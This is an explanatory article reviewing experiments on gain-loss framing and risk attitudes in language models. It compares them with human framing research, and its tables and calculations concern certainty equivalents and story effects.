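Each model had to find the action with the highest expected V(Δ) in two scenarios. Each scenario had a loss and a gain version, and each model answered every version 50 times. When allowed to call several actions equally good, o3 did so in 200 of 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. (Payne reports 100% for both in the text, but the table shows GPT-4o's four exceptions.) When they had to choose one action, both models chose the sure option in every valid answer (199 from o3 and 200 from GPT-4o).

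Payne concludes that framing effects "disappear entirely" without the story and must therefore depend on its language. But the prompt also included an instruction to maximise the expected value of V, with V(Δ) = Δ, which means being risk-neutral. Any model that followed this instruction would have to call the options equal, whatever its own attitude to risk. If V(Δ) were Δ^0.88 instead, as in prospect theory, the sure option would be the only correct answer. According to one of o3's explanations, the value function was linear and "hence the decision maker is risk-neutral".

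The loss version contained no losses either, because the possible changes are +0.5, 0, +1 and +2 whether the starting value s₀ is −3 or 0. The prompt gives the probabilities of these changes directly, so s₀ doesn't affect the calculation. Identical answers to the two versions show that the models did the same calculation correctly both times.

The main experiment and the symbolic test therefore differ in two important ways at once.

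| | No objective stated | Told to maximise expected value |
|---|---|---|
| **With a story** | Payne's main experiment | Not tested |
| **Without a story** | Not tested | Payne's symbolic test |

Filling the top right cell would show whether a coach told to maximise expected points still chooses BLITZ. If not, the missing objective caused much of the effect. Later researchers have used the bottom left cell, a plain gamble with no stated objective, as a number-only baseline.

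The forced choices are harder to interpret. Payne attributes them to the models' own aversion to variance, and o3 did call the risk-free option "a natural tie-breaker". But that option, A₁, was also first on the list, so a model that always picked the first of several equal options would have made the same 399 choices. The worded scenarios in Payne's appendix also put the safest option first.

Order affects some models, though perhaps not by much. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. With loss wording, Jev chose the gamble in none of 250 answers when the sure outcome came first, and in 15 of 250 when the gamble came first. An effect of that size would not explain 399 unanimous choices. Order can't explain the differences between Payne's loss and gain versions, because it was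 the same in both.

Jev's answers also show that a count of final choices can miss a large shift in the probabilities behind them. Jev chose the sure outcome in all 500 answers with gain wording and 485 of 500 with loss wording, but the probability it assigned to the gamble was 34 percentage points higher, on average, with loss wording. In an edited version of the problem, all 1,000 choices were for the sure outcome, although loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points. Payne's symbolic test recorded only final choices, so it could have missed such a shift.

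### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have raised similar objections to experiments on people, including the disease problem. For example, in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that two descriptions must be information equivalent as well as logically equivalent (each true whenever the other is). Information equivalence means that a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which description the speaker used.

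Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give the argument a simple form. Let C be some relevant fact, such as a treatment having an unusually good record. If speakers say "A" more often when C is true than when it is false, and otherwise say "B", then:

P(C | speaker says "A") > P(C | speaker says "B")

Another experiment tested whether speakers behave like this. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. When black and white each came up three times, 83% reported the number of black results if the die had only one black side, but 36% did if it had five. People mention what exceeds their expectations, so a doctor who talks about a treatment's survival rate may be hinting that the rate is higher than usual.

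It is less clear whether this explains the disease problem. In another of their experiments, people read a complete description of both programmes, said which they preferred and then described them to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a listener initially thought the two preferences equally likely, hearing "saved" would raise the probability that the speaker favoured the sure programme from 50% to 63%, and hearing "die" would lower it to 27%.

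But these speakers usually described the gamble in terms of both saving and dying, whichever option they preferred, while the disease problem uses the same wording for both programmes. Sher and McKenzie wrote that they didn't know whether leaked information was important in such problems. McKenzie and colleagues still consider this an open question, because someone would have to show why describing both options as gains should favour the sure one.

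Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects on different grounds that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. In an experiment about 600 people at risk in a war zone, Mandel asked participants how they had understood the number, and 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so participants who read the numbers as "at least" had good reason to choose differently between the two versions, and only they showed a framing effect. When the description added that the other 400 would not be saved, most participants read the number as exact and the framing effect disappeared.

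Background information in a cover story can also change how people interpret the same number. When Mandel explained that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% of people took "200 saved" to mean at most 200.

Other researchers have disputed how much this explains. When Mandel inserted the word "exactly" in one of his experiments, the difference between the two versions shrank from 32 percentage points to 16, but that reduction was not statistically significant. The psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about two and a half times as many people in *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013) and found a strong framing effect despite the precise wording. In class exercises that a colleague had run using "exactly", 63% of students chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 lives, and 25% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. McKenzie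 and colleagues add that an "at least" reading seems implausible for gambles over money, which also produce framing effects.

The best evidence on complete descriptions comes from *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026). It repeats, with 1,697 American adults, an experiment from *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024). Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and the gamble came first half the time. With the usual incomplete wording, 23.8% chose the gamble when the outcomes were gains and 47.5% when they were losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%.

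Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the effect, but not all of it. Earlier studies that found no effect typically had fewer than 100 people in this comparison, whereas DeKay had 477. DeKay suggests that the remaining effect arises because "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", even in a complete description. A model with that assumption accounted for the remaining effect, although DeKay added it after planning the study.

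The parts a description leaves out can matter more than whether it mentions gains or losses. In terms of the disease problem, people in one of DeKay's gain conditions chose between "200 saved" and "a 2/3 chance that no people are saved", and only 11.3% took the gamble. People in a loss condition chose between "400 people die" and "a 1/3 chance that no people die", and 82.3% took the gamble. Leaving out other parts reversed the usual pattern, with 62.0% taking the gamble in the gain condition and 20.7% in the loss condition.

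One of these comparisons closely resembles the options in Payne's merger, career and final scenarios. In both versions of those scenarios, the sure option mentions only the good part of the outcome, as points gained or as a decline prevented, while the gamble includes both success and failure. When DeKay changed a sure option from "200 people are saved" to "200 people do not die" and described both outcomes of the gamble, the share choosing the gamble rose from 23.8% to 25.5%. If language models react to such wording roughly as people do, the wording explains very little of the swing in the final, and the 15-point deficit is a more likely cause.

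## Does gain or loss wording have the same effect whatever the topic?

If loss wording simply makes a chooser take more risks, the effect should be about as large in a story about a disease as in one about a reserve fund. Payne's experiment can't test this because it changed the situation along with the wording. Four studies from 2026 control the wording more tightly. Chandramouli and Gernand worded four topics as both gains and losses. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* compares the classic disease problem with an edited version, and Ge and colleagues used gambles over money with no story.

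### Four topics, each in both wordings

Chandramouli and Gernand's problems put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 units of municipal equipment in a storm or 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third of what is at risk, and the gamble saves all or none of it. Six models, all answering directly, chose 30 times in each version of each problem.

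With gain wording, the models chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of their answers. With loss wording, the share ranged from 5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model chose the safe option more often with gain wording, as prospect theory predicts, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

The original set used gain wording for people and money, and loss wording for equipment and trees. When the wordings were swapped, every model still chose the safe option at least 23 points more often with gain wording. Differences between topics can't explain this, because models that were merely more careful with people and money would have chosen the safe option more often with loss wording after the swap.

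The same check isn't possible for the study's human participants, because all 198 students saw only the original set, with the two gain problems first. When they had read little or no extra information before deciding, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain problems and 49% in the loss problems. The wording, the topic or the order could have caused that difference.

Some of the models' gap may come from what the option descriptions leave out. As in the disease problem, the description of the safe option gives only part of its outcome ("200 people are saved for certain"), while the description of the gamble includes both success and failure. According to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, the usual pattern in people can grow stronger, disappear or reverse, depending on whether the descriptions give only positive information, only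 negative information or both.

Chandramouli and Gernand report results by topic only for runs in which the models first read two to four short information cards about the options. Most of the details on the cards favour the safe option, so the gap between gain and loss wording is generally smaller than in runs without cards. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option with gain wording than with loss wording.

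| Model | All topics, no cards | Outbreak, with cards | Storm, with cards | Fund, with cards | Wildfire, with cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 33 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 16 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 18 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 49 | 47 | 12 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 53 | 40 | 79 | 42 |

The gap differs from problem to problem. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the outbreak problem. The original set alone would not have revealed this, because its outbreak problem always had gain wording. In that set, both models had gaps of at most 2 points once they could read cards.

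But the problems also differ in how they state the odds. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of success in the outbreak and the storm, while in the fund and the wildfire the chance is unknown and "plausibly between 10% and 50%". In five of the six models, both problems with an exact chance had larger gaps than both problems with a range. That pattern fits the difference in how the odds are stated at least as well as it fits the difference in topic. At the middle of the range, 30%, the gamble keeps 180 units on average, compared with 200 for the safe option. The cards may also have contributed to the pattern, since the worst-case card calls failure "Likely" only in the fund and the wildfire.

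GPT-4o-mini is the exception. Its gap between gain and loss wording is largest in the fund problem, where it chose the safe option in only 19 of 90 answers when the money was described as lost.

### A topic or a sentence?

Chandramouli and Gernand also had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, write two paraphrases of each original problem. The changes were slight, and the numbers and the gain or loss wording stayed the same. In one paraphrase, "200 people are saved for certain" became "200 people will definitely be saved", and "health officials" expected the disease.

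When the models had no cards, the gap still varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model. Each version had 60 answers with gain wording and 60 with loss wording, so chance alone would typically spread the three gaps over 10 to 15 points. Chance could easily produce the 7-point difference but not the 50-point one.

With cards, GPT-4o-mini's gaps in the four topics differ by at most 39 points, but paraphrasing alone moved its overall gap by 35 to 48 points. There is therefore little reason to think that the subject itself makes the model treat reserve funds differently from storms.

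For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, paraphrasing moved the gap by no more than 12 points when the models had cards, while the outbreak differed from the other topics by about 25 to 32 points. This looks more like a real difference between topics. However, Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased only the original problems, so the sentence behind the difference, "400 people will die for certain", had only one wording. It also uses a different verb from its counterparts, since people "die" while equipment, money and forest are "lost". The difference may come from the deaths, the word "die" or the models' earlier exposure to the problem in textbooks, and the study did not test which.

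Jev, the decision model, provides an even starker contrast between two texts. It returns a probability for each option rather than a written answer, and it selects the option with the higher probability. With two options, its confidence score is:

confidence = 2 × (probability of the selected option) − 1

In the classic disease problem, confidence fell from about 90% with gain wording to between 16% and 25% with loss wording, so the probability of the gamble rose from about 5% to about 40%. This was still below the 50% at which Jev would select it. In the edited problem, confidence instead rose with loss wording, from between 32% and 43% to between 57% and 60%, so the probability of the gamble fell from about 31% to about 21%.

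Loss wording thus made the gamble more attractive in one text and less attractive in the other. This is good evidence that Jev doesn't apply one fixed rule to losses, but only weak evidence that the topic matters. The study had only one original and one edited problem, so their exact sentences or how familiar they were could also explain the difference.

Another test in the same study shows how misleading results from only two texts can be. Jev had to judge whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The combination can't be more likely than the job alone. Jev was right in all 500 answers to the classic version and wrong in all 500 answers to an edited version. In 30 further scenarios, it was always right in 11, always wrong in 9 and inconsistent in 10. The study includes no such set for gain-loss wording, so we don't know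 whether the reversal in the edited problem was typical.

### Loss wording can also discourage risk

Zhang and colleagues used far more texts, with 60 decisions in each of four domains: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one decision, a user is considering investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain version states a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version states a 40% chance that it will not. Each decision appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. The model answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rates the risk from 1 to 5 and gives a brief explanation.

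The recommendation changed with the wording in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 comparisons (0.63%). The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version (1,301 cases), followed by "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases). Loss wording therefore made the advice less favourable in at least 92% of the changes.

This is the opposite of the outbreak and storm results, where loss wording made the models more willing to gamble. The difference is probably due to the alternative to gambling. In Chandramouli and Gernand's problems, loss wording turns the safe option into a certain loss, and the gamble is the only way to avoid it. In the startup example, the user can keep the money. Loss wording describes only the risky action and draws attention to the chance of failure.

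Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 1998 typology from psychology that separates risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, from attribute framing, which describes one feature of a thing positively or negatively. A surgeon who gives either the survival rate or the death rate of an operation is using attribute framing, and Zhang and colleagues' prompts are close to that. The effect of gain or loss wording depends on which options it describes, so a rule such as "loss wording makes models bolder" fails even when the topic stays the same.

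The size of the effect also depended on the odds. Loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. When the odds are poor, the loss version states a high chance of failure ("80% chance that it will not"), which may explain the larger effect.

The explanations changed along with the ratings. Three people who didn't know which wording the model had seen read 140 pairs of answers. They rated the action as sounding riskier in the answers to loss wording (an average of 3.51, against 3.24 for gain wording) and rated those answers as more directive (3.55 against 3.23).

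Zhang and colleagues break their results down by model and by probability, but not by domain. Nobody can therefore say from the published results whether wording matters more in medical advice than in financial advice, although this is the best of the four studies for finding out. The published figures do show that decisions differed in how sensitive they were. The 95% confidence interval for the 32.4% runs from 30.5% to 34.4%, and it comes from repeatedly resampling the 240 decisions. Its width therefore reveals roughly how far the rate of change varied between them:

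standard deviation between decisions ≈ (34.36 − 30.48) / 3.92 × √240 ≈ 15 percentage points

Even if every decision were equally sensitive to wording, the standard deviation across decisions would be about 9 points, because each decision had only 28 combinations of model and probability. Some of the excess over 9 points could come from models that made the same change at several probabilities. The rest would mean that wording matters more in some decisions than in others. With 60 decisions per domain, a comparison of two domains should be able to detect a difference of about 6 points.

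These results depend less on exact wording than those from four problems. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the decisions in a more conversational style and tested three models on them. Changing the framing changed the recommendation in 36.8% of comparisons using the original text and 34.2% using the rewritten text. When they repeated a rewritten prompt unchanged, the answers differed only 7.1% of the time, so random variation explains little of the effect. The rewriting might still have changed the framing effect substantially for individual decisions, since increases in some and decreases in others would cancel out in the average.

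However, the prompts give little information about payoffs. The startup investor doesn't say what success would earn or whether failure would lose all $8,000, so the expected value can't be calculated. "Uncertain" is often a sensible answer, and a small hint may be enough to move a model away from it. The user's wording could be such a hint, because someone who mentions the chance of failure may already have doubts. Sher and McKenzie described this kind of leaked information. The study shows that advice depends on wording, but it doesn't show that the models neglected payoffs they had been given.

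### When the losses are real

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles over money. They report that conversational models are sensitive to gain-loss framing and that reasoning models are not. But an appendix shows that the "loss" versions changed the outcomes as well as the wording. Winning 3,500 for certain became losing 3,500 for certain, and the other amounts changed sign too.

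| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Risk-neutral choice for gains | Risk-neutral choice for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 | B | A |

Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same outcome as letting 400 die, whereas winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes. Psychologists call a switch in risk preference between gains and real losses the reflection effect, as *Reflection in Preferences for Multioutcome Lotteries* (1985) explains. It is easy to confuse with a framing effect, and Fagley (1993), in *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects*, corrected an article that had mixed up the two.

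This distinction determines whether switching choices is consistent with following the payoffs. Someone who follows the payoffs should make the same choice both times if only the description changes. But when gains become losses, a risk-neutral chooser should switch in all three pairs, because the option with the higher expected gain now has the higher expected loss.

Ge and colleagues took this into account in their measure of "frame consistency". If p is the share of answers that choose option A, then:

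frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A score of 1 means that the choices for losses mirror those for gains. This suits comparison with a risk-neutral chooser, but very different choosers can have the same score. The table applies the measure to the second pair of gambles, with option A listed first.

| Chooser | Choice for gains | Choice for losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
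| Risk-neutral | Gamble | Certain loss | 1 |
| Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates | Certain gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Picks at random | Either, equally often | Either, equally often | 1 |
| Always prefers certainty | Certain gain | Certain loss | 0 |
| Always picks the first option | Gamble | Gamble | 0 |

The chooser that follows prospect theory and the risk-neutral chooser give opposite answers both times, yet both get a perfect score, as does choosing by coin flip. A chooser that dislikes risk enough to take the certain option every time scores 0, even though its preferences are coherent.

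This makes two of the findings hard to interpret. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people seemed much less influenced by gain-loss framing than conversational models were. But they treated the 360 people as a single chooser, and a group that splits fairly evenly has a high score for frame consistency whatever its members were thinking. Conversational models were also strongly influenced by the order of the options. A model that tends to pick the first option will have a low score even if gain-loss framing has no effect on it.

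The result for reasoning models is better supported because it doesn't rest on this measure alone. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the risk-neutral chooser. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. Unlike Payne's gamble, each of these pairs has one option with a better average payoff, so the reasoning models were responding to the payoffs.

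Comparing related models suggests that training causes the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the other conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Larger Qwen models and the open Olmo 3 models differed in the same way.

Some models followed the payoffs less closely when the numbers were presented differently. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the leading reasoning models moved only moderately away from risk-neutral choices. Conversational models moved much further, as did nearly all of the smaller open models, including those trained to reason. Some models may therefore follow payoffs only when they are presented in a form that makes calculation easy.

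### Do reasoning models ignore the wording?

The results for bare gambles seem to contradict Payne's results for o3, a reasoning model. On Payne's scale from −2 to +2, the effect for o3 was +1.64 in the final, −0.48 in the career move and nearly +0.3 in both the maritime crisis and the border dispute. Ge and colleagues didn't test o3, but the difference between models is probably not the main reason for the apparent contradiction.

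In Ge and colleagues' gambles, one option has a higher expected value, so anyone who wants the most money on average can choose by calculation. In Payne's gamble, the options have equal expected values, and only the story gives a reason to prefer one. The same model could therefore choose by expected value when one option is better and by the story when the options are tied. Payne's loss versions also changed the situation, not only the wording.

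The advice study supports the idea that the task matters as well as the model. With bare gambles, gain-loss framing barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. But when Gemini gave advice, its recommendation changed with the wording in 32.6% of comparisons. GPT-5, another reasoning model, changed its recommendation in 33.4%. GPT-4o-mini, a conversational model, was by far the most sensitive at 63.3%, but GPT-4.1-mini, also conversational, changed in only 29.2%. Wording can evidently still affect reasoning models when the prompt gives them nothing to calculate.

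Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. But that finding concerned real losses, so we can't use it to predict what a reasoning model would do when "200 people are saved" is reworded as "400 people will die". A model that calculated the expected values would find them equal, as in Payne's gamble, and would still have to choose between the options. It might choose the safe option in both versions, or its choice might depend on the wording.

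None of the four studies answers this question. Together, they show that wording can strongly affect models that answer directly, even when the story and the outcomes stay the same, and that the effect varies between texts and can change direction. They don't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the sentences that describe it or the way a problem states its odds. None of them varied the values of a certain option and a gamble within a story, so they can't show how much better one option must be to outweigh the wording.

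Chandramouli and Gernand's problems would be a good starting point for separating the effect of the topic from the effect of the particular text. All four topics could use the same one-in-three chance, with 30 different texts per topic, each in a gain and a loss wording. At eight answers per prompt, each model would give 1,920 answers, the same number Chandramouli and Gernand planned to collect.

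## Do newer models follow the story or the numbers?

Payne kept the payoffs fixed. In November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, varied them in 13 realistic stories and eight versions of a token game to see how much expected value a model gives up before it switches. They also compared current models with older ones from the same families. In four of seven families, the older model's choices often depended on the story, while the newer model chose almost the same way as when it saw only numbers.

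### Measuring the effect of a story

In one of the stories, the model advises a government during a drought. One crop yields 4 tonnes per hectare for certain, and the other yields either 7 tonnes or 1 tonne, with equal probability. The experimenters repeat the question with different sure yields, each in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention the other versions. They list the sure option first in half of the conversations.

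As the sure yield rises, most models switch from the gamble to the sure crop. The experimenters fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the share of sure-crop answers. The certainty equivalent is the yield at which this curve crosses 50%.

Tonnes of grain can't be compared directly with years of life or numbers of users, so the next step puts every certainty equivalent on the same scale:

u = (certainty equivalent − worse outcome) / (better outcome − worse outcome)

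The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value is halfway between them, and a risk-neutral chooser has a u of 0.5. A lower u means more caution. For example, a model that switches at 3.4 tonnes has a u of (3.4 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.4.

This caution might come from the numbers rather than the story, because some models play safer when a gamble is larger or its outcomes are further apart. Each model therefore also faced plain dollar gambles with no story. These had expected values of $4, $20, $100 and $200, and standard deviations of 15%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the expected value. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For an even gamble, it is half the distance between the outcomes.) A surface fitted through the 16 results gives the number-only baseline, which is the u to expect from that model for any bare gamble of a given size and spread. Then:

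story effect = u in the story − u on the baseline for the same numbers

A negative effect means that the story made the model more cautious.

Claude Opus 5, for example, answered questions about a story in which an AI system is growing. Expanding one platform at a time guarantees a certain number of monthly users, while launching everywhere at once leads to either 50 million or 2 million. Mikaelson and colleagues report a story effect of −0.31. The baseline in the table is interpolated from the figures they publish for Opus 5.

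| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the gamble | (50 + 2) / 2 | 26 million users |
| Standard deviation relative to expected value | 24 / 26 | 0.92 |
| Baseline u for these numbers | Interpolated | About 0.43 |
| Certainty equivalent without the story | 2 + 0.43 × 48 | About 23 million |
| u in the story | 0.43 − 0.31 | About 0.12 |
| Certainty equivalent in the story | 2 + 0.12 × 48 | About 8 million |

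Opus 5 would give up about 3 million expected users for a guarantee when given only the numbers, and about 18 million when given the story.

The sure amounts rise in steps, which limits the method's precision. In the token game, the sure amount rises one token at a time against an even chance of 20 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 tokens, or a u of 0.475. A model that always follows expected value would get the same result if it took the sure option when the two tie at 10 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's slight apparent caution may therefore only reflect how it breaks ties.

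Mikaelson and colleagues say a story moved a model only if the effect exceeds half a step by more than the statistical uncertainty. This avoids counting noise, but it also makes changes in how a model breaks ties hard to detect. A model that took the sure option in a tied crop story and the gamble in a tied energy story would show an effect of just one step, about the smallest the test can detect. Payne tested only ties, so we can't tell from the new results whether a 2026 model would still choose the sure option in Payne's career-move story and the gamble in the story about the final.

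### Twenty-one conditions and two generations

In seven of the stories, something belonging to an AI system is at stake: its computing speed, user ratings, energy, training data, tools, autonomy or reach. The other six are about medical treatment, a pension fund, crops, a subway extension, a school curriculum and wildlife. The token game adds eight conditions, in which the tokens go to the model itself, another AI or a person. In some versions, the tokens also determine something else, such as extra processors or money.

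| Family | Older model | Conditions that moved it | Newer model | Conditions that moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | 11 | Sonnet 5 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT | GPT-4o | 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 |
| Llama, Kimi and GLM combined | Llama 3.3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6 | 26 | Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | 39 or 40 |

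The paper gives both figures for Sonnet 5 in different places. The last row is the overall totals (65 of 131 usable conditions for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones) minus the four named families. In the first four families, only the pension fund condition still moved a newer model.

The increase in the last row, which looks like a trend in the opposite direction, has more to do with the baseline than with the stories in Llama 4 Maverick's case. Llama was cautious with bare dollar gambles and close to risk-neutral in nearly every story, so 15 conditions count as large shifts towards risk. Its explanations suggest that without a story, it treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and picked a default, which was sometimes cautious, whereas a story gave it a purpose to work from. Seven of the 15 shifts are also doubtful because they compare gambles over tokens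 with a baseline in dollars, and Llama was less cautious with tokens even without a story.

GLM-5.2 was the most cautious model on the baseline, with a u as low as 0.16, and it too was closer to neutral in many of the other conditions. A model can therefore show a large story effect while following expected value quite closely within the stories. A simpler measure is how often a model chooses the option with the lower expected value. The newer model did this less often in every family except GLM.

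The pairs differ in more than age. Gemini 2.5 Pro is compared with a model from Google's lighter Flash line, and GPT-4o, a conversational model, with one that ran at its default reasoning setting. But in a separate experiment on bare token gambles, which tested several generations of OpenAI models with extended reasoning off, the average certainty equivalent of the full-size models still rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Extended reasoning at the time of the answer can't explain that part of the trend.

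The count of conditions that moved also leaves out some smaller effects. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash's certainty equivalent was 9.5 tokens when it played for itself and 1.06 tokens lower when it played for a person who would receive $10 per token, a statistically reliable shift. GPT-5.6 stayed at 9.5 in all eight versions of the game.

More caution on behalf of a person is not necessarily an error, because the prompt asked the model to estimate that person's preferences, and people tend to give up some expected value for certainty. A model that never adjusts for the person may be following the numbers instead of the instruction to estimate preferences.

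### Why the pension fund still mattered

In the pension story, the model manages the retirement savings of public school teachers. One fund guarantees an annual return for ten years, and the other returns either 12% or 2% a year, with equal probability. In one run, GPT-5.6 chose a guaranteed 5.5% over this gamble, which averages 7%, on the grounds that the risk was less appropriate for a pension fund.

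That could reflect reasoning about an implied objective, since a pension fund exists to pay pensions, or a semantic association between retirement savings and prudence. The objective alone doesn't clearly favour caution. If the fund needs about 7% a year to pay what it has promised, a guaranteed 5.5% is certain to fall short, while the gamble succeeds half the time. The coach who needs 2 points faces the same choice. Caution makes sense only if a decade at 2% would do much more harm than a decade at 5.5%.

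Gemini 3.8 Flash took a guaranteed 5.5% in one run, arguing that this would protect retirees from hardship, but rejected a guaranteed 5% in another, arguing that it would almost certainly leave the fund short.

Even the expected value depends on what the manager is trying to maximise. The average annual return is 7%, but returns compound. Over ten years, each dollar grows to an average of:

0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ $2.16

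A guaranteed return would have to be about 8.0% to match the risky option's expected wealth, so a manager who maximised expected wealth would turn down a guaranteed 7.5%. The study would score that choice as risk-seeking. Some models did such calculations. Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 replies that used a quantity specific to the subject, such as wealth after compounding, and 74 of them were about the pension fund.

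There was only one pension text, so its effect may not extend to other financial decisions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, provide some evidence that it might. They found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose an annual portfolio from options described by their expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The fitted formula was:

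value = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

For Sonnet 4.6, β was about 0.005. A portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% therefore has a value of 10 − 0.005 × (900 + 100) = 5, the same as a guaranteed return of slightly over 5%.

The prompts stated the expected returns, so difficulty calculating them can't explain this caution. But the prompts also stated the standard deviation, which could lead a model to consider it, and the main experiment was entirely about portfolios. The caution could come from the financial setting, the way the options were described or the lack of room to reason.

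A smaller test by Mikaelson and colleagues gives more evidence about why a story matters. They took stories in which models had been cautious and varied the prompts. In three stories, the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, and u moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. In three others, the bad outcome was just a smaller quantity, and u moved by 0.15 to 0.24. In some stories, including the one about crops, most of the movement came from adding a sentence that gave the model the goal of maximising the quantity.

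We would expect this if the models were filling in a missing objective, because telling them the goal would then change their choice, and telling them what a bad outcome leads to would make that choice harder to shift. But six stories are too few to rule out that the models simply associate dramatic words such as "seized" with caution. An experimenter could test between these explanations by keeping the bank story and changing the level at which regulators seize the bank.

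### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5 responded to the stories much more than the other leading models did. Nine of the 13 stories made it more cautious than its baseline, and none made it take more risk. Stories about an AI system's own autonomy, reach, energy and computing speed had the largest effects.

The autonomy story had an effect of −0.44, which puts the certainty equivalent close to the worse outcome. Under one governance framework, the system makes a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review, and under the other it makes either 80 or 10. In one reply, Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, although it had correctly calculated that the gamble averaged 45. It explained, "I don't think expected autonomy is the right thing to optimize here."

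If a model doesn't want as much autonomy as possible, its certainty equivalent no longer measures its attitude to risk. The options also differ in more than their numbers, because the bad outcome occurs when "errors in the framework trigger a safety review". Opus 5 took this as evidence that the framework was unreliable. The energy and computing stories are similar, with a cooling protocol that malfunctions and a routine that introduces instabilities. Anyone who thinks a malfunction does harm beyond the lost energy should want a higher expected payoff before gambling, just as a leader who cares about casualties should in Payne's border dispute.

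Opus 5 therefore seems to have responded to consequences that the story implied, although this doesn't settle whether so much caution is appropriate. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 calculated the same average of 45 and chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34. So newer models don't inevitably move towards plain arithmetic. The company doesn't explain the difference either, since Anthropic makes both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the stories hardly affected Sonnet 5.

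Opus 5 also responded to details that should matter less. Another experiment kept the token gamble the same but used 37 rewritten versions of the prompt and 31 versions that each added a different sentence. Some of the added sentences were short cover stories, such as "This is a gambling simulation." Others mentioned a financial advisor or a poker group who would see the answer. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens.

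| Model | Repeated runs | Added sentence | Order of options | Sure amounts shown separately or together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

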